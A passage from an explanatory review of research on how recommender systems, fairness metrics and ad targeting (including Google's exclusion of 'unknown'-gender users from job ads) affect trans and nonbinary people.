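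The library format that supplies these genders allows any term, and even dates for when a gender applied. But the international file that Ekstrand and Kluver used contains only "male", "female" and "unknown". The detail is lost between one database and the next, much as Facebook's 56 extra genders were lost before they reached advertisers.

When an author's records listed different genders, Ekstrand and Kluver marked the gender "ambiguous" and excluded the book, which affected fewer than 2.5% of rated books. Records can conflict because two authors share a name, but they could also conflict because one library has updated a trans author's record and another has not. Excluding these books may therefore remove trans authors in particular.

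Vaez Barenji, Parajuli and Ekstrand (2025) followed the same rule in *User and Recommender Behavior Over Time*, a study of Goodreads from 2007 to 2017. The share of readers' interactions that went to books by women rose from about 30% to just over 50% by 2011 and then stayed fairly stable. These figures cover only authors with a usable label. The dataset identifies 155,888 of its 612,241 authors as men and 87,904 as women, which leaves out the other 60%. Any nonbinary authors in that 60% can't be distinguished from authors whom no library has described.

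The closest thing to a published result for trans and nonbinary people concerns the subjects of Wikipedia articles. *Leveraging Recommender Systems to Reduce Content Gaps on Peer Production Platforms* (2023) examines SuggestBot, which recommends articles for volunteers to improve. The researchers divided biographies into cisgender men, cisgender women, and transgender and nonbinary people, and estimated how each category affected editors' responses. Editors responded more to biographies of women than of men.

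The estimate for the third category was −12.48 with a t-statistic of −0.04, which implies a standard error of about 312, so the result is too uncertain to use. Estimates like this usually appear when a category has very few cases and none of them has the outcome the model predicts. For the next stage, a controlled experiment, the researchers added the small category to the women's, which, taken literally, puts biographies of trans men in the female group.

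### Measures for two groups and for many

Missing data is one reason for these exclusions, but some measures would leave people out even if the data were complete. *Recommender Systems for Sustainability* (2024), an overview of the field, gives a typical definition:

fairness = 1 − |accuracy(male) − accuracy(female)|

The formula cannot include a third group, and neither can a ratio of men's scores to women's. Ekstrand and Kluver's statistical model is also limited to two groups, because it estimates the probability that a woman wrote a given book and treats every other author as a man. Pinney and colleagues cite it as a method that cannot be extended to other genders.

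Alternatives are easy to write down. Melchiorre and colleagues use the average gap over every pair of groups. If μ is a group's average score, then

RecGap = (sum of |μ_g − μ_h| over all pairs of groups) / (number of pairs)

With two groups, this is the difference between their scores. Researchers could also report the largest gap, which is the highest group score minus the lowest, or only the lowest group score. If a recommender scores 0.50 for men, 0.48 for women and 0.38 for nonbinary users, the largest gap is 0.12 and the lowest score is 0.38.

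| Measure | Men and women only | All three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − the male–female gap | 0.98 | Not defined |
| Average gap over pairs | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Largest gap | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Worst-off group's score | 0.48 | 0.38 |

In a two-group study, this system would look nearly perfect. The other measures reveal the problem, but each has a weakness. The average gap between pairs of groups shrinks as researchers add groups that get good recommendations. With four groups at 0.50 and one at 0.38, only four of the ten pairs differ, so the average falls to 0.048 even though the worst-off group is no better off. The largest gap stays at 0.12, but a company could close it by making recommendations worse for everyone else. Doing that would not improve the worst-off group's score, so that score is probably the best single number to publish, preferably beside all the group averages.

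Creators are harder to handle because someone has to decide how much exposure each group should get. Giving men, women and nonbinary artists a third each would greatly favour the 0.2% of artists who are nonbinary, while exposure in proportion to their numbers would give them almost none. A rule like FA\*IR's, which applies only when a group's under-representation is statistically significant, would do little for them. With a target of 0.2% and the usual 5% threshold, a list could run to almost 1,500 artists before the rule required a nonbinary one.

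Some researchers add a user's gender to a language model's instructions, much as Rotar and colleagues did with pronouns, and check whether its recommendations change, rather than comparing groups of users. *CFaiRLLM* (2024) describes an earlier framework that treats such a change as unfair, and argues for a test that considers the user's known preferences. In its example, telling the model that the user was female produced mostly different films, but both lists contained two films that the user was known to like. The system was therefore unfair under the earlier framework but fair under the new test.

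An advantage of the earlier standard is that a researcher could test the word "nonbinary" without any nonbinary users in the dataset. But the test shows only how the word changes the list of recommendations. Judging whether nonbinary people get good recommendations requires data on what they like.

### Small numbers

Even with a third option on the form, a dataset the size of MovieLens would have trouble measuring how well it serves nonbinary users. Suppose that 0.5% of its 6,040 users were nonbinary, or about 30 people, and that users' quality scores had a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% interval around a group's average is roughly

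± 1.96 × 0.2 / √n

where n is the number of people in the group. For 30 people this is ±0.07, compared with ±0.01 for the 1,709 women. If the nonbinary users averaged 0.45, their true average could be anywhere from 0.38 to 0.52. That would be compatible with much worse recommendations than women get at 0.48, and also with better ones.

Matching the precision of the estimate for women would take 1,709 nonbinary users, or a dataset of roughly 342,000 people if 0.5% of them are nonbinary. An interval of ±0.02 would take 384 nonbinary users, or about 77,000 people in all.

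These numbers are large for a university project but small for a streaming service. At the same rate, the Last.fm dataset's 120,322 users would include about 600 nonbinary people, enough for an interval of ±0.016. The comparison can't be made there because the dataset has no third gender label. Having too few nonbinary users is therefore a weaker excuse for omitting the comparison than it sounds, particularly for large companies.

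Leaving out nonbinary people because there are too few of them is easier to justify in studies of artists, even with a sample of 950 nonbinary artists, because exposure in music is extremely unequal. In the simulations by Ferraro and colleagues, the Gini index, which is 0 when all artists get equal exposure and 1 when one artist gets all of it, was around 0.95. A few stars can therefore determine a whole group's total, and adding or removing one of them could reverse the result. Reporting the median artist's exposure beside the total would help, though many artists would have no exposure.

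The simplest way for researchers to handle small numbers is pooling, which combines small groups until they are big enough to analyse. The TREC Fair Ranking track, a shared test for search systems, started with more than 20 gender identities from Wikidata. Its organisers counted trans men as men and trans women as women, then combined the remaining identities into a third category. This respects people's genders better than moving everyone who is not a cisgender man into the female group. But Pinney and colleagues point out that it can hide discrimination against trans men and trans women, because they are counted within larger groups. Researchers who have the detailed labels could avoid this by also comparing trans people with cisgender people.

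Oversampling, or recruiting more people from a small group than its share of the population, gives more reliable estimates for that group. A study could recruit 400 nonbinary users rather than rely on the few in a random sample. It would then have to give each of them less weight when calculating an average for all users. The researchers would also need to find these users and persuade them to share both their gender and their viewing history. Volunteers from an LGBTQ+ organisation might differ from other nonbinary people in age and taste.

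Repeating existing data, as Melchiorre and colleagues did with women's listening histories, would not make up for having so few nonbinary users. They repeated each woman's history about three and a half times, but 30 nonbinary users would each have to appear about 144 times to match the 4,331 men in MovieLens. The recommender would learn the quirks of those 30 people, and the interval around their average would still be ±0.07.

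Thirty people are plenty for interviews, however, and Pinney and colleagues recommend deliberately including nonbinary people in small qualitative studies. Interviews can show how users experience a recommender's failures, which an accuracy score may not capture, though they cannot estimate how often those failures occur.

### Do people prefer recommendations with less gender bias?

Fairness studies usually judge recommendations by formulas, without asking users whether they like them. Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) did ask users in *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*. They were repeating an earlier experiment in which 200 US college students preferred biased recommendations of college majors to de-biased ones. The two versions in that experiment differed in more than gender bias, so Krause and colleagues designed a comparison that better isolated its effect.

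They used a catalogue of 100 adult-education courses and a recommender trained on the choices of 284 people, of whom 210 were women. Some courses appealed much more to one gender. Women chose a class on vegan Black Forest cake 38% of the time when they saw it, and men 9% of the time. During training, the de-biased version learned a separate bonus or penalty for each course for each gender:

score = u · v + c + g × c_female + (1 − g) × c_male

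Here u and v are the vectors for the user and the course, c is the course's general popularity, and g is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man. To make recommendations, the software sets both gender terms to zero, which leaves the part of the score not attributed to gender. This barely affected accuracy in tests on existing data.

Krause and colleagues then recruited German speakers through Prolific, a site that supplies study participants. Each person made ten choices among courses, received recommendations from the standard or the de-biased system, and rated them. Half also read a short explanation of gender bias that said their list was free of stereotypes, whichever system had produced it. The analysis covered 762 people, 378 women and 384 men.

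Women rated the standard recommendations significantly higher than the de-biased ones. Men slightly preferred the de-biased ones, but the difference was not significant. The explanation made no significant difference. Krause and colleagues suggest that the standard system may have served women better because women made up 74% of its training data. A recommender trained mostly on men might produce the opposite result, so the study does not show that women like stereotypes. The participants were also rating imaginary course choices, and might be more careful with real courses that took time and money.

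Krause and colleagues kept only people who answered "male" or "female", because they were studying stereotypes about men and women. The software did not require this. The standard system had no gender input, and the de-biased one set its gender terms to zero, so both could have made recommendations for a nonbinary person from the ten choices alone. Nonbinary participants could have rated the lists, even if there were too few of them for a separate average. It is not known whether they would prefer the de-biased version. They may be especially tired of stereotypes, or may find that removing the "gender" part of a score also removes courses they like.

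A smaller study did include one person who was nonbinary or of another gender. Khan, Herder and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of Fairness and its Impact on User Choices in Music Recommendation*, asked 28 people in the Netherlands to rank 20 songs. Participants then saw labels for the songs' connections to gender, age, nationality and LGBTQ+ culture, and could change their rankings. Twenty-four kept their original rankings. The paper describes women and nonbinary artists as under-represented, but all the songs in its gender category were by women. With only 28 participants and three songs per category, the study shows at most that labels like these do not easily change people's minds about familiar songs.

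### What a "gender-fair" result can hide

Some studies define fairness as a balanced list of recommendations. *Overhead-free User-side Recommender Systems* (2024) tests a tool that lets ordinary users re-balance the accounts that X recommends. For Tom Hanks's account, X suggested only men, while the tool's list was "completely balanced" between men and women. This is a clear improvement for women, but a list can get a perfect score by this standard without including a nonbinary person. Replacing a man or a woman with a nonbinary person in an evenly split list of ten would lower the score.

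Equal average accuracy for men and women can also hide poor accuracy for trans users. Suppose that a recommender scores 0.50 on average for both men and women in a dataset the size of MovieLens, except that 15 of the 1,709 people recorded as women are trans men, for whom it scores 0.30. The women's average falls by 0.002, far less than the margin of error of ±0.01. Even if the system scored zero for all 15, the average would fall by only 0.004, and the study would still report no gap. Correcting their labels would not help, because 15 people would affect the average for 4,331 men even less. To find the failure, the audit would have to record who is trans or recruit trans users separately.

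## What do trans and nonbinary people say about the ads and feeds they get?

Trans and nonbinary people complain about ads and posts that get their gender wrong, and about ads that reveal their gender to someone else who can see the screen. Some say a feed has made them feel recognised. These accounts come from interviews and small surveys, which show what happens to people but not how often. They also rarely show whether a particular ad resulted from a gender label, the person's browsing or chance.

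Sampson, Encarnacion and Metaxa (2023), in *Representation, Self-Determination, and Refusal*, interviewed 18 LGBTQ+ people about online advertising and heard mostly negative accounts. Participants found the ads stereotyped and tokenising, with advertisers using a narrow image of LGBTQ+ people as a gesture towards all of them. Sampson and colleagues connect this with "homonormativity", the habit of showing only LGBTQ+ people who look conventional in every other respect, which leaves out those who belong to several marginalised groups.

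Participants wanted better ads but distrusted the tracking behind them, and asked for more control and even a right to opt out entirely. These wishes conflict, because a shop that wanted to show a trans man suits cut for his build would first have to find out, or guess, that he is trans. Sampson and colleagues consider the distrust more fundamental, and relate it to a theory of refusal, in which people reject being sorted at all.

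The study's summary describes all 18 participants as LGBTQ+ but doesn't say how many were trans or nonbinary. A gay cisgender man and a nonbinary woman could both call an ad stereotyped and mean different things, so the findings are only indirect evidence about trans people.

Other surveys suggest that the distrust extends beyond this group. Most X users who gave an opinion in the survey by Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues did not want the platform to assume their gender. The Advocate's *Can queer people trust AI* reports a study by Haimson in which trans participants had more negative views of AI than cisgender participants. Haimson expects people who do not fit standard categories of gender or race to be sceptical of technology that relies on categories.

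### Ads for the wrong gender's products

There is little direct evidence about ads for the wrong gender's products, though they are the obvious complaint. An essay from the Systemic Justice Project quotes Kendra Albert, an instructor at Harvard Law School's Cyberlaw Clinic, on bra ads. Albert says someone who has chosen a custom gender on Facebook and then gets bra ads may conclude that other people see them as a person who would want a bra. This is Albert's informed opinion about how such ads affect people, and it doesn't include a count of how many people get them.

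Albert also points out that advertisers use gender as a stand-in for other traits, here whether a person has breasts and wears bras. Not all women need a bra, and some people who are not women do. The ad is also poor evidence of how the person was labelled, since the shop may not have targeted it by gender.

More people have described being misgendered by other users. *MisgenderMender* (2024) surveyed 33 adults in the United States who were not cisgender or had at some point changed the words they used for their gender. Most had experienced misgendering on social media, and about a quarter (roughly eight people) had experienced it in news articles, biographies and AI-generated text. The survey recruited partly through Queer in AI and the International Society of Non-binary Scientists, so its respondents probably notice software's mistakes more than most people do.

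A sign-up form can cause the same trouble before any ad appears. O'Reilly-Kime (2023) surveyed 49 nonbinary people, mostly in the UK, in March 2022 for *Building and Restructuring Social Media Platforms for Non-Binary Users*. Of the 36 who finished the survey, 17 said the gender options on a form affected whether they kept using a site, and 19 said the options had no effect. O'Reilly-Kime had expected more people to be unaffected. Only 21 of the 49 used the word "nonbinary" to describe their own gender, and five gave more than one description.

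### Weight-loss ads and other ads about the body

Wu, Bice and colleagues (2023), in *The Slow Violence of Surveillance Capitalism*, collected accounts of bad experiences with ads based on people's online activity. They used Prolific to ask 1,275 adults in the United States whether such an ad had recently made them feel violated, and surveyed the 420 who said yes, 315 of whom described what had happened. The survey cannot show how common these experiences are, because it included only people who had reported one.

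The 315 people included eight trans men, seven people who were genderqueer or gender-nonconforming, and three with a "different identity". The published table has no row for trans women, though some may have chosen "female".

Two participants described weight-loss ads. One began to get ads for weight-loss programmes and erectile dysfunction on other sites after using an anonymous forum about eating disorders, and called the ads damaging to both mental and physical health. The other had talked about weight with friends and family and felt that every diet ad on Instagram was pointing out their insecurities. Wu and colleagues do not identify either participant as trans.

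Trans people may well have extra reasons to find such ads painful. Gender dysphoria, the distress that a mismatch between a person's gender and their body or how others treat them can cause, is often about the features these ads promise to change. A trans man whom a platform labels female could get slimming ads that promise a more feminine figure. This is a reasonable inference from how targeting works, but nobody describes it in Wu and colleagues' published accounts.

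### Ads that reveal that someone is trans

Wu and colleagues quote two trans people at length, and both describe accurately targeted ads. One was not out as trans on Facebook, where they used a neutral name and had many relatives as friends. Facebook still began showing them ads for online hormone treatment and chest binders, which flatten the chest. They had not shopped for similar products and did not know how Facebook had inferred that they were trans.

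The other person was scrolling on a phone before a meeting, among co-workers who did not know they were transgender, when a large ad for a trans pride flag appeared. They closed the phone at once and no longer open it in the same room as colleagues. Both people feared being outed, but neither reports that anyone found out.

Other participants' experiences show that the fear is realistic. One shared a Facebook login with their mother, who saw ads for explicit content in the feed and took them as a sign of what her child had been looking at. The relationship between them was uncomfortable for a long time afterwards. Another shopped for lingerie at home and then saw lingerie ads on a work computer with a colleague beside them.

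A male/female label could not have produced the binder ads by itself, because it does not mark anyone as trans. Software that learns from behaviour could have, if this person's activity resembled that of people who had bought binders, but that is a guess. Participants' own guesses were often poor. Several were convinced that their phones were listening to their conversations, which journalists and researchers have repeatedly debunked. People's reports of which ads they saw deserve more trust than their explanations of why they saw them.

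Many people try to prevent this kind of exposure by being open only in some places. In O'Reilly-Kime's survey, 34 of the 36 people who finished it disclosed something about their gender at least some of the time, but many mentioned family as a reason to hold back. One wrote, "I put my pronouns on accounts that my family doesn't know about." For *Queer Joy on Social Media* (2025), Steeds, Clinch and colleagues surveyed 100 LGBTQ+ people in the UK and Ireland in January 2024. Those who posted about being queer did so mostly for other LGBTQ+ people, and participants worried that unsupportive people they knew would see the posts.

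Ad systems can undo this separation. A broker that merges records by email address, as in the example of Kit, would combine an account where someone lists their pronouns with one where they hide them from relatives. An ad based on the merged profile could then appear on the account where the person is not out.

Ads inside chatbots may carry the same risk, according to the four people who considered them in a workshop for *Queering the Audits* (2026). They feared that a company could use what people confide to a chatbot, such as coming out, to time ads for moments when they are vulnerable, and that it could steer queer users towards hostile communities and away from supportive ones. These are predictions about a hypothetical scenario the four were given.

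### How users explain their feeds

Most research on feeds concerns TikTok. Its "For You" page shows each user videos picked by software, mostly from accounts the user does not follow. Because TikTok does not explain its choices in detail, users form their own explanations of how the system works, which researchers call folk theories.

Karizat and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Folk Theories and Identity*, interviewed 15 TikTok users in the United States. Participants believed that TikTok's algorithm suppressed content connected with certain groups, defined by race, body size, disability, class, LGBTQ identity or politics. Karizat and colleagues call this belief the Identity Strainer Theory.

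The 16 LGBTQ+ users interviewed for Simpson and Semaan's *For You, or For"You"?* (2021) had a more mixed experience. Their TikTok feeds both affirmed and violated their identities. According to a summary in *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024), they felt that TikTok unfairly censored LGBTQ+ creators and pigeonholed LGBTQ+ viewers by showing them a narrow, conventional version of queer life. People in Sampson and colleagues' interviews made a similar complaint about stereotyped ads. The problem would be worse for a nonbinary person if most of the queer videos in their feed were about gay men, but the researchers' published summary does not separate nonbinary participants from gay men.

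Williams, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten Black women and nonbinary TikTok creators to study how race and gender together affected their experience of content moderation. A creator in that position who loses viewers has several possible explanations and no way to tell which is right.

Users test their theories by deliberately liking or lingering on certain videos and watching how their feed changes. This works quite well for learning which actions change the feed, but it is a weak test of suppression. If a trans creator's video gets 200 views, TikTok may have held it back, the first viewers may have scrolled past, or the low count may be due to chance. A better test would be to post matching videos from matched accounts that differ only in whether the creator is visibly trans, and to repeat this many times.

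Arseneault (2025) partly checked what users said by combining 11 interviews of young queer TikTok users with "research personas", accounts that a researcher runs as an invented user to document how the feed adapts. Without such checks, interviews are good evidence of what users believe and how those beliefs change their behaviour, but much weaker evidence of what TikTok's software does.

### Visibility and attack

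*Characterizing Network Structure of Anti-Trans Actors on TikTok* (Leitner, Morstatter and colleagues, 2025) summarises interviews by the researcher Michael Ann DeVito with transfeminine creators, meaning trans women and others whose gender is on the feminine side. The creators knew that promotion by the recommender brought them opportunities but also exposed them to attack. They developed ways to limit the danger, which DeVito calls algorithmic trapdoors. Other research cited in the paper describes opponents falsely reporting queer videos as inappropriate to train the recommender to show them less.

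Leitner and colleagues studied who replies to whom on TikTok. They collected videos and comments through hashtags such as #protecttranskids and #whatisawoman, then through other hashtags that appeared alongside them. Trans and nonbinary annotators labelled a sample, and a language model used those examples and a set of definitions to classify other videos as pro-trans, anti-trans or neutral. TikTok returns no results for many explicit slurs, so much of the anti-trans material used euphemisms and coded phrases.

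The replies contained many interactions between people who posted pro-trans videos and people who posted anti-trans ones. Leitner and colleagues interpret this as further evidence that trans people are targets. Targeting probably explains some of these interactions, but the pro-trans category includes videos that rebut anti-trans claims, so in others pro-trans posters may have been responding to anti-trans ones. The neutral category also covers only videos unrelated to trans people, so every video that touched on the subject counted as pro-trans or anti-trans.

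Reply data cannot show what the feed recommended to anyone, but it suggests how a feed could push hostile videos at trans users without using any gender label. *Recommended Selves* (2026), by Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, reproduces a simplified formula for ranking posts. The formula adds up the predicted chance that the user will like a post, three times the chance of a comment, ten times the chance of a share, and four times the expected viewing time. It then subtracts points for likely fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait.

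Suppose a trans woman likes 40% of the friendly videos she sees and seldom comments on them, but replies to one in five hostile videos to object. If sharing, viewing time and penalties are the same for both kinds of video, the scores are as follows.

| Video | Chance of a like (× 1) | Chance of a comment (× 3) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 40% | 2% | 0.40 + 0.06 = 0.46 |
| Hostile | 0% | 20% | 0 + 0.60 = 0.60 |

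The hostile video ranks higher because she argues with it. The formula has no penalty for hostility, and a coded phrase may get past the earlier stage where platforms remove rule-breaking posts. Real platforms use different weights and many more signals, and may count an angry comment differently, so the example shows only that the problem can arise. The problem would affect anyone who argues online, but trans people have more reason than most to answer videos about whether they should exist.

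Recommendations of people can be unwelcome too. Fairplay (2023), a children's advocacy group, found that 43% of the LGBTQIA+ young people it surveyed said social media recommended a stranger to them every time they used it or several times a day, compared with 35% of other young people. These figures rely on respondents' memories, and the LGBTQIA+ figure does not separate trans and nonbinary people from the rest of the group.

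### Feeling recognised by a feed

Many queer users like their feeds. The Trevor Project, a US suicide prevention charity for LGBTQ young people, found that they felt most "safe and understood" on TikTok, according to News Is Out (2024). The same article cites a 2022 review that concluded social media may support LGBTQ young people's mental health, though the evidence was weak because the samples were small. For a student thesis, Purpur interviewed 15 queer people aged 18 to 24, nearly all from the United States. Many of them credited algorithms for largely positive experiences.

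The University of Colorado Boulder reported that one LGBTQ+ TikTok user whom Simpson, Semaan and Andrew Hamann interviewed in 2020 called the experience "a huge validation of yourself". Lee, Mieczkowski and colleagues (2022) compare TikTok's feed to a crystal because users saw in it a many-sided self that changed over time. Such a feed may suit some nonbinary people better than a gender column in a database, since it can show videos by trans men one week and by drag queens the next without assigning the viewer a gender.

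Some people say that their feeds reflected their identity before they recognised it themselves. Brown discusses the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix had recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify had suggested a playlist described as "sapphic". He argues that people can learn about themselves from such experiences. People already learn about themselves from friends and relatives, and a recommender draws on behaviour that friends do not see.

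The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that algorithms only generalise from groups of people, and that someone who lets an algorithm tell them what they think or feel is no longer making up their own mind. Brown replies that House did not do this. The recommendations led her to ask whether she might be bisexual, and she answered the question herself. Doyle says his objection applies only when a person accepts the algorithm's answer without weighing it against other evidence.

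Brown's bigger concern is that users cannot see why they get a recommendation. He imagines Hao, a bisexual man who sees a lot of LGBTQ+ content and concludes that he behaves like other LGBTQ+ people, when the real reason may be that he lives in the Castro, a gay neighbourhood of San Francisco. Hao already knew he was bisexual, so the mistake does him little harm. Brown also imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who gets posts aimed at conservative Muslim women because of where she lives in London. She assumes the posts reflect her behaviour and sees less of her family. Brown concludes that recommendations need explanations if people are to learn about themselves from them.

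His examples concern sexuality and religion, but his argument also applies to gender if used carefully. Suppose a feed shows many videos by trans people to 60% of trans users and 5% of everyone else. If 1% of users are trans, then of every 10,000 users, 60 trans people and 495 others would see the videos, so about one in nine viewers would be trans. Getting these videos is a fair reason to think about one's gender, but not a good basis for a conclusion. Someone may get them just because they have been arguing with anti-trans accounts.

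Heggestad is more sceptical of these stories in *Coming Out through Algorithms*, arguing that articles with titles such as "TikTok Made Me Gay" credit the technology and ignore other influences. The stories also come from people who felt the suggestion fitted them. People who saw the same videos, briefly questioned their identity and decided they were straight or cisgender have less reason to write about it.

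A feed and a hidden label therefore raise different concerns. Someone watching a feed of videos can still decide for themselves what their gender is, at least if they realise there is a question about it, whereas a stored "F" records a decision that someone else has already made.

### Does the distress of misgendering extend to software?

*Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020), a computer science paper, summarises psychological research that links misgendering by other people to lower self-esteem, more dysphoria and depression, and in some cases suicidal thoughts. A common explanation is the minority stress model, in which stigma adds to the ordinary stresses of life. Much of the evidence is correlational. Misgendering may cause the distress, but people with unsupportive families may be both misgendered more often and more distressed for other reasons, and people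 who are already depressed may remember slights more readily.

According to Quaresmini and Zanotti, misgendering harms trans men and trans women by denying that they belong to their gender, and harms nonbinary people by erasing their gender and forcing them into the category of man or woman.

Unlike a hostile colleague, software has no intentions. Quaresmini and Zanotti conclude that its errors are not morally wrong in the way deliberate misgendering is, but that the people who design and deploy it still have a duty to prevent them. The face-classification paper suggests that a computer's error could hurt more than a person's, because people regard computers as objective and final. That is plausible when a screen greets a trans woman as "sir", but some people might shrug off a machine's mistake more easily than a relative's. The paper did not test which reaction is more common.

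Psychological findings apply best when people see the label, as in X's settings, and less well when they see only an ad, which they may not connect with their gender. People who see neither are not exposed to what usually causes distress. Many respondents to the X survey had not known that X had guessed their gender, so the guess cannot have upset them until they found out.

Marketing experiments from 2016, described in the Systemic Justice Project's essay, support the idea that awareness of targeting matters. People who believed that their browsing had triggered an ad for a "sophisticated" restaurant began to see themselves as more sophisticated and became more interested in the restaurant, but only if the implied label was at least partly believable. The essay infers that gendered ads are unlikely to make nonbinary people think of themselves as men or women, but may change how they think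 the world sees them. Its author knew of no study of how such labels affect young people who are still working out their gender, and who might find a wrong label believable enough to be influenced by it.

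## Who misses ads for jobs, housing and public services?

When an advertiser limits an ad to users a platform has labelled male or female, people with neither label don't see it. Google allowed this for job, housing and credit ads in the United States until 2021, and still allows it for many other ads, including those for public services. People with a male or female label can miss ads too, because delivery software shows some ads mostly to men and others mostly to women. Researchers have often measured how ad delivery differs between men and women, but not how it differs between trans or nonbinary people and everyone else.

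### Unticking "unknown"

Google ad campaigns include users labelled male, female and unknown by default, so gender doesn't restrict who may see an ad. If an advertiser excludes "unknown", the ad can reach only users labelled male or female. An advertiser might do this just to get cleaner statistics, without thinking about gender identity.

Google's account form offers four answers for gender: male, female, "rather not say" and a box for a custom gender. A Google spokesperson said that Google grouped people who chose either of the last two with people whose gender it could not determine or infer, according to The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People* (2021). Nonbinary people who answered accurately could therefore miss job ads that excluded this "unknown" group, unlike those who picked male or female to get through the form.

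The Markup, a news site that investigates technology, found two job ads on YouTube that had excluded the unknown group, one for FedEx and one for Dewey Pest Control, a California-based chain. It found them through New York University's Ad Observer, which collects Google's explanations of why users saw an ad. Those explanations showed only that the employers had targeted by gender, but Google confirmed that both had excluded unknown users. Google also said that about 100 advertisers, out of many thousands, had done the same with housing, credit or job ads.

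After discussions with the US housing department, Google had already banned advertisers from excluding men or women from such ads, but advertisers could still use the "unknown" box. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the box had effectively let advertisers discriminate by gender despite the company's policies, and promised a change within weeks.

Google's figure of 100 counts advertisers, so it doesn't show how many ads were involved or how many people missed them. The employers' motives are also unclear. FedEx declined to comment on its recruiting and Dewey did not reply.

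Pauline Kim, a law professor at Washington University in St. Louis, told The Markup that there was no case law on excluding trans or nonbinary people from online ads, and little on whether restrictive targeting counts as discrimination. She thought someone could argue that deliberately excluding nonbinary people was sex discrimination. But nobody can tell from an unticked box whether the exclusion was deliberate, and people have no reason to complain about an ad they never saw.

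### What Google allows now

Google's *FAQs related to the update to the Personalized advertising policy* now require advertisers to set male, female and unknown all to "Enable" for housing, employment and credit ads in the United States and Canada. Advertisers must also remove any bid adjustments based on gender. At least as written, the policy closes the gap that The Markup found.

The same FAQs let these advertisers exclude users of unknown age or unknown parental status. Someone who browses without logging in probably has no label for age or gender, so excluding people of unknown age could remove many of the people the gender rule protects. This exception may be out of date, because Google's *Restricted targeting in Personalized advertising*, as it stood in May 2026, does not mention it and tells advertisers to enable every age, gender, parental status and marital status.

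The same job ad may still use gender targeting outside the United States and Canada. Google's rule covers job listings, recruiters and job-search databases, but Google says that ads for career advice and employment training may fall outside it. So a college could probably limit ads for a welding course to users labelled male or female, but an employer could not do this with ads for welding jobs.

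Meta likewise bars advertisers in the United States, Canada and some European countries from targeting housing, employment or credit ads by gender, according to *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (Meta, 2023).

Public services are not on Google's list of restricted categories, so a city could advertise a free clinic or a rent-relief website only to users labelled male or female. It might do so to be fair, by running one campaign for women and another for men with equal budgets. Everyone in the unknown group would miss the ads, just as they missed the FedEx ad.

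### A campaign for small businesses

Corpus and Koenecke looked for a way to balance a campaign without losing those users. They worked with the state agency that wanted its small-business ads to reach women and men equally. The ads promoted a website with information about taxes, grants and support for people starting businesses. Women own 39% of US businesses.

The original ads ran on Google Search for 31 weeks, from April to November 2024, in two campaigns with the same keywords and an average budget of $65 a day each. Google's software set bids to get as many clicks as possible in one campaign and as many "conversions" as possible in the other. A conversion was a further click on a useful link after someone reached the website.

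Ad delivery is skewed when a platform shows an ad disproportionately to one group although the advertiser wanted to reach groups in proportion. Corpus and Koenecke measured it as

skew = M / (M + F)

where M is the number of times users labelled male saw the ad (their "impressions") and F is the number for users labelled female. A value of 0.5 means an equal split, and anything higher means that men saw the ad more. The same formula works for spending, with dollars in place of impressions.

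A six-week trial in January and February 2025 tested budget splitting, which replaces one campaign for everybody with several campaigns for different groups, each with its own budget. Google does not let advertisers target only users whose gender is labeled unknown, but they can target that group together with users labeled male or users labeled female.

The trial ran one campaign for women and one for men, each with half the budget. At different times and on different days, it alternated between including users of unknown gender in the men's campaign and including them in the women's. The table compares the original campaigns with the trial's, which are split by whether they included users of unknown gender.

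| Who could see the ads | Click campaign: spending | Click campaign: impressions | Conversion campaign: impressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (original) | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.486 |
| One gender plus unknown | 0.532 | 0.547 | 0.494 |
| One gender only | 0.499 | 0.522 | 0.526 |

In the original click campaign, men saw the ad more often and accounted for more of the ad spending. One likely reason is that users labelled male clicked more, so software set to maximise clicks could get more of them by showing those users more ads. The conversion campaign had no consistent gender skew from week to week.

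Keeping unknown users reduced the skew in impressions only slightly, from 0.550 to 0.547. At the scale of the original campaign, about 400 more women would see the ad, compared with more than 4,000 under single-gender targeting. Those 400 are about 0.3% of the roughly 140,000 impressions with a male or female label, a total inferred from the published numbers.

Even that small gain is uncertain. The 99% confidence interval for the 0.547 runs from 0.533 to 0.561, which includes the original value. It excludes 0.5, so by Corpus and Koenecke's test the ads still did not reach men and women equally. The spending result looks better, but its interval of 0.495 to 0.568 includes both an equal split and the original 0.563, so six weeks of ads on a small budget were not enough to distinguish between them.

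Single-gender targeting split spending almost equally between men and women and reduced the skew in impressions more, but did not eliminate it. Men got 49.9% of the money and 52.2% of the impressions, so showing the ad to a woman cost about 10% more than showing it to a man, or about 6% more if users of unknown gender are included. At the single-gender prices, the agency would have needed to spend about 52% of the budget on women to get equal impressions. Corpus and Koenecke therefore advise advertisers to keep adjusting the split. In the conversion campaign, single-gender targeting turned a slight skew towards women into a larger one towards men.

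The clearer benefit of keeping unknown users was lower cost. The price per thousand impressions was lowest in the original campaign for everyone, highest in the single-gender campaigns, and in between when the campaigns included unknown users. Corpus and Koenecke didn't run single-gender campaigns as a separate experiment, but approximated them using the single-gender half of their trial. The evidence therefore supports keeping unknown users mainly because doing so costs less than single-gender targeting and stops the agency from excluding people.

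Price can skew other public-interest campaigns too. Google gives advertising grants to nonprofits but caps their bids at $2 per click, and Corpus and Koenecke point out that such a cap can keep ads from groups that cost more to reach, often women. They also recommend that agencies consider offline outreach. Leaflets in public libraries, for example, can reach people whom Google has never labelled.

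### What the skew figure leaves out

The skew formula leaves out unknown users, so a campaign can improve its score by excluding them. Suppose an ad gets 1,000 impressions, of which 440 go to men, 360 to women and 200 to unknown users. The skew is 440/800, or 0.55. If the advertiser unticks "unknown" and divides the 1,000 impressions evenly between men and women, the skew becomes a perfect 0.50, but unknown users no longer see the ad.

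Corpus and Koenecke left unknown users out because the agency was comparing its ads with the state's population, which it took to be half male and half female. The agency had no expectation about how many unknown or nonbinary users the ads should reach. They note that an advertiser with a different baseline could extend the formula.

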